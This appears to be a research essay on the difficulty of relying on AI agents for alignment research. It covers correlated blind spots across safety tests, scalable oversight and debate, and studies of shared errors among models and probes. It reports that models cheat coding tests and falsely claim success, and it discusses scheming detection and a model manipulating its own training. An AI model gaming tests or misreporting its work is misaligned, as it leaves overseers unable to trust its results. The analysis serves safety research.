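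Human scientists have often misjudged such questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, and they abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment and special relativity. That mistake did little harm while it lasted, but a laboratory that wrongly concludes a powerful model is safe might discover its error only after deploying the model.

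Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors in human research:

- **Optimisation pressure.** Training rewards work that reviewers approve, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss.
- **Alien mistakes.** An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which tells the model under study that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.
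- **Correlated research.** Agents with the same weights and training are likely to make the same mistakes.
- **Volume.** Agents can produce far more studies than people can, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry and makes connections between studies harder to see.
- **Arguments people cannot follow.** A solution for superintelligence might depend on concepts that no human reviewer understands.

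The evidence that models make serious errors is good. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The evidence that reviewers miss more of the errors made by AI is weaker. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and experts who reviewed two AI-written machine learning papers for Kirgis and colleagues easily rejected both. But those experts had spent months on the same questions, an advantage that reviewers of work on new questions would not have.

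Errors could also spread if agents start to design the measures that other agents try to score well on. People designed "performance gap recovered", the score used in the weak-to-strong study. If an agent had designed it and made a subtle mistake, that mistake would affect every choice of method based on the score.

### Five tests with one blind spot

An assessment can be badly wrong even when every study in it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model is not scheming. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but if all ten assume that the persona selection model correctly describes how language models behave, and it doesn't, they could all fail together.

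Suppose a laboratory runs five tests for a hidden problem, and each misses the problem 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

$$0.3^5\approx0.24\%$$

Now suppose the tests share a blind spot that is present 20% of the time and makes all five fail. For each test to miss 30% overall, it must miss 12.5% of the time when the blind spot is absent, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The chance that all five miss the problem becomes

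$$0.2+0.8\times0.125^5\approx20\%$$

This is about 80 times higher, even though each test looks as good as before when examined alone. Adding more tests with the same blind spot would make almost no difference.

This difference affects the final assessment. Suppose the laboratory initially sees a 10% chance that the model has the problem, and the tests never raise false alarms. If all five tests find nothing, that chance falls to about 0.03% if the tests are independent, but only to about 2.2% if they share the blind spot. A team that wrongly assumed independence would therefore underestimate the chance of the problem by a factor of nearly 80.

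Shared weights and training data are only one source of such correlations. Human reviewers share biases, and whole fields rely on the same methods. Some correlations are easy to see, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but others could appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at the same time.

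A laboratory could base its assessment on fewer studies, which would make the links between them easier to trace. But if an agent chose those studies, people would have to trust its choice. Safety engineers in other industries sometimes map how pieces of evidence depend on one another using Bayesian networks, diagrams that assign probabilities to each link. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help, though a map can include only the links that somebody has thought of.

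### Two remedies and their open problems

Human approval is an unreliable guide on these tasks, so training agents to win more approval will not make them good at the work. One alternative is to train them on related tasks that people can mark, and to rely on the skill generalising. For instance, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then be good at designing new tests.

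Such an agent learns what happens in the existing tests, so if those tests don't measure honesty, the new one won't either. Researchers also cannot measure how well the skill has transferred, because they would have to mark the harder task, which they don't yet know how to do. They would need either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result or a better way of evaluating the harder task.

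Some people expect models trained on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to become good at fuzzy ones too, and point out that models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so models have had a useful training signal for it. The writing example therefore does not show that skill will transfer to tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

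The other remedy is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. OpenAI planned to use one such method, recursive reward modelling. In another, debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right, ideally by examining one small point that settles the dispute.

Splitting a question into parts does not always make it easy to answer. One part of a safety assessment might be deciding how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model apply to an ordinary one, and experts may disagree about this as much as about the whole assessment. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate a new string theory paper, however finely the task was divided and however many debates they heard. Aligning a human-level AI researcher requires less of evaluators, because they would be judging work closer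 to a colleague's.

Combining the answers is even harder. Debate was designed for arguments in which a conclusion follows from its premises, so one false premise is enough to defeat the argument. A safety assessment combines probabilities, and as the five tests show, correct answers about each part can produce a badly wrong overall estimate. According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing method handles this problem satisfactorily.

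One proposal is to have an agent condense a large collection of studies into a few new ones, so that people have less to read and fewer correlations to untangle. Researchers could score the result by whether a different agent can predict the original conclusions from it. Another proposal is for one team to use an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while a second team tries to find them with AI help. This would show how many errors get past reviewers in practice, a figure the argument lacks.

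### Whether narrow tools escape the problem

A person can often directly check what a single-task tool produces, such as a reported bug or a recommended paper. This avoids much of the difficulty of judging individual outputs, though less of it when the output describes a model's internal states.

The outputs of narrow tools are also hard to combine. Suppose a company examines a new model with Petri, an introspection adapter and an activation oracle, and none of them finds anything wrong. Someone still has to decide how safe the model is, and must consider whether the tools share blind spots, as a reader of ten papers by one agent would. In Wentworth's story about the manager, the tool for reading the model's internals worked perfectly, and the mistake came afterwards.

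To detect the shared blind spot, the company would have to run every tool on the same models and count how often they all fail together. Testing each tool separately would not reveal it, since each of the five tests in the example misses 30% of the time with or without the blind spot. A small set of models could be enough. On the 56 models in AuditBench, five tests with the shared blind spot would all fail on about 11, while five independent tests would probably never all fail on the same one.

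That experiment would still use planted behaviours, so it could fail to reveal a kind of naturally arising misalignment that all the tools miss. The main advantage of narrow tools here is that they usually produce few enough reports for a person to check. By contrast, the agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* produced far more methods than anyone could check by rerunning them.

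### Copies, rival models and different tools

A laboratory could try to reduce shared errors by using different models instead of copies of one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures how much this helps with Fermi estimation, or making rough guesses at quantities. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two guesses from the same model and 0.59 for guesses from two different models.

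A standard formula converts such a correlation, *r*, into the number of independent opinions that *k* correlated ones are worth:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

By this measure, 30 guesses from one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent guesses, and 30 from different models are equivalent to only 1.65. The difference matters for automated research, where copies of one model often check one another's work, as they did in the August study. Models also tend to rate their own output more highly, which is another reason for a laboratory to use a different model as the checker.

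Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Together, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. The majority vote was no better than the best single model, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little.

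People did better: the human annotators were worth between 4 and 5.8 independent judges across three datasets. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar gap in forecasting. Errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations among human forecasters typically range from 0.1 to 0.3.

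These studies used fairly old or small models, but newer models' errors may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. This result rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail. But Chen also proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails together, so a laboratory has to measure joint failures directly.

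It might seem more promising to combine different kinds of tool, such as one that reads a model's answers and another that reads its activations. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared these two approaches using 15 open models. They measured how often two readers both accept the same false statement, which depends on each reader's error rate, *p*, and the correlation between their errors, ρ:

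$$P(\text{both accept})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When both readers used the models' written answers, they accepted the same 13.3% of false statements. When both used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the figure fell to 9.1%. The probes did better because they were individually more accurate, although their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. These figures compare two text readers with two probes, so they do not directly show what a laboratory would gain by using one of each.

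Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed how often both probes were wrong. The share of false statements that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Improving accuracy can help more than reducing correlation. If two readers each accept 20% of false statements and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the formula gives a joint rate of 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that rate to 8.2%, while reducing each reader's error rate to 15% instead lowers it to 6.8%.

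Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both readers about two opposite statements, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both readers accept both statements, they must share an error. If both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent. The check is less useful for readers trained to be consistent, since they rarely contradict themselves, and these are the readers a laboratory would most want to use.
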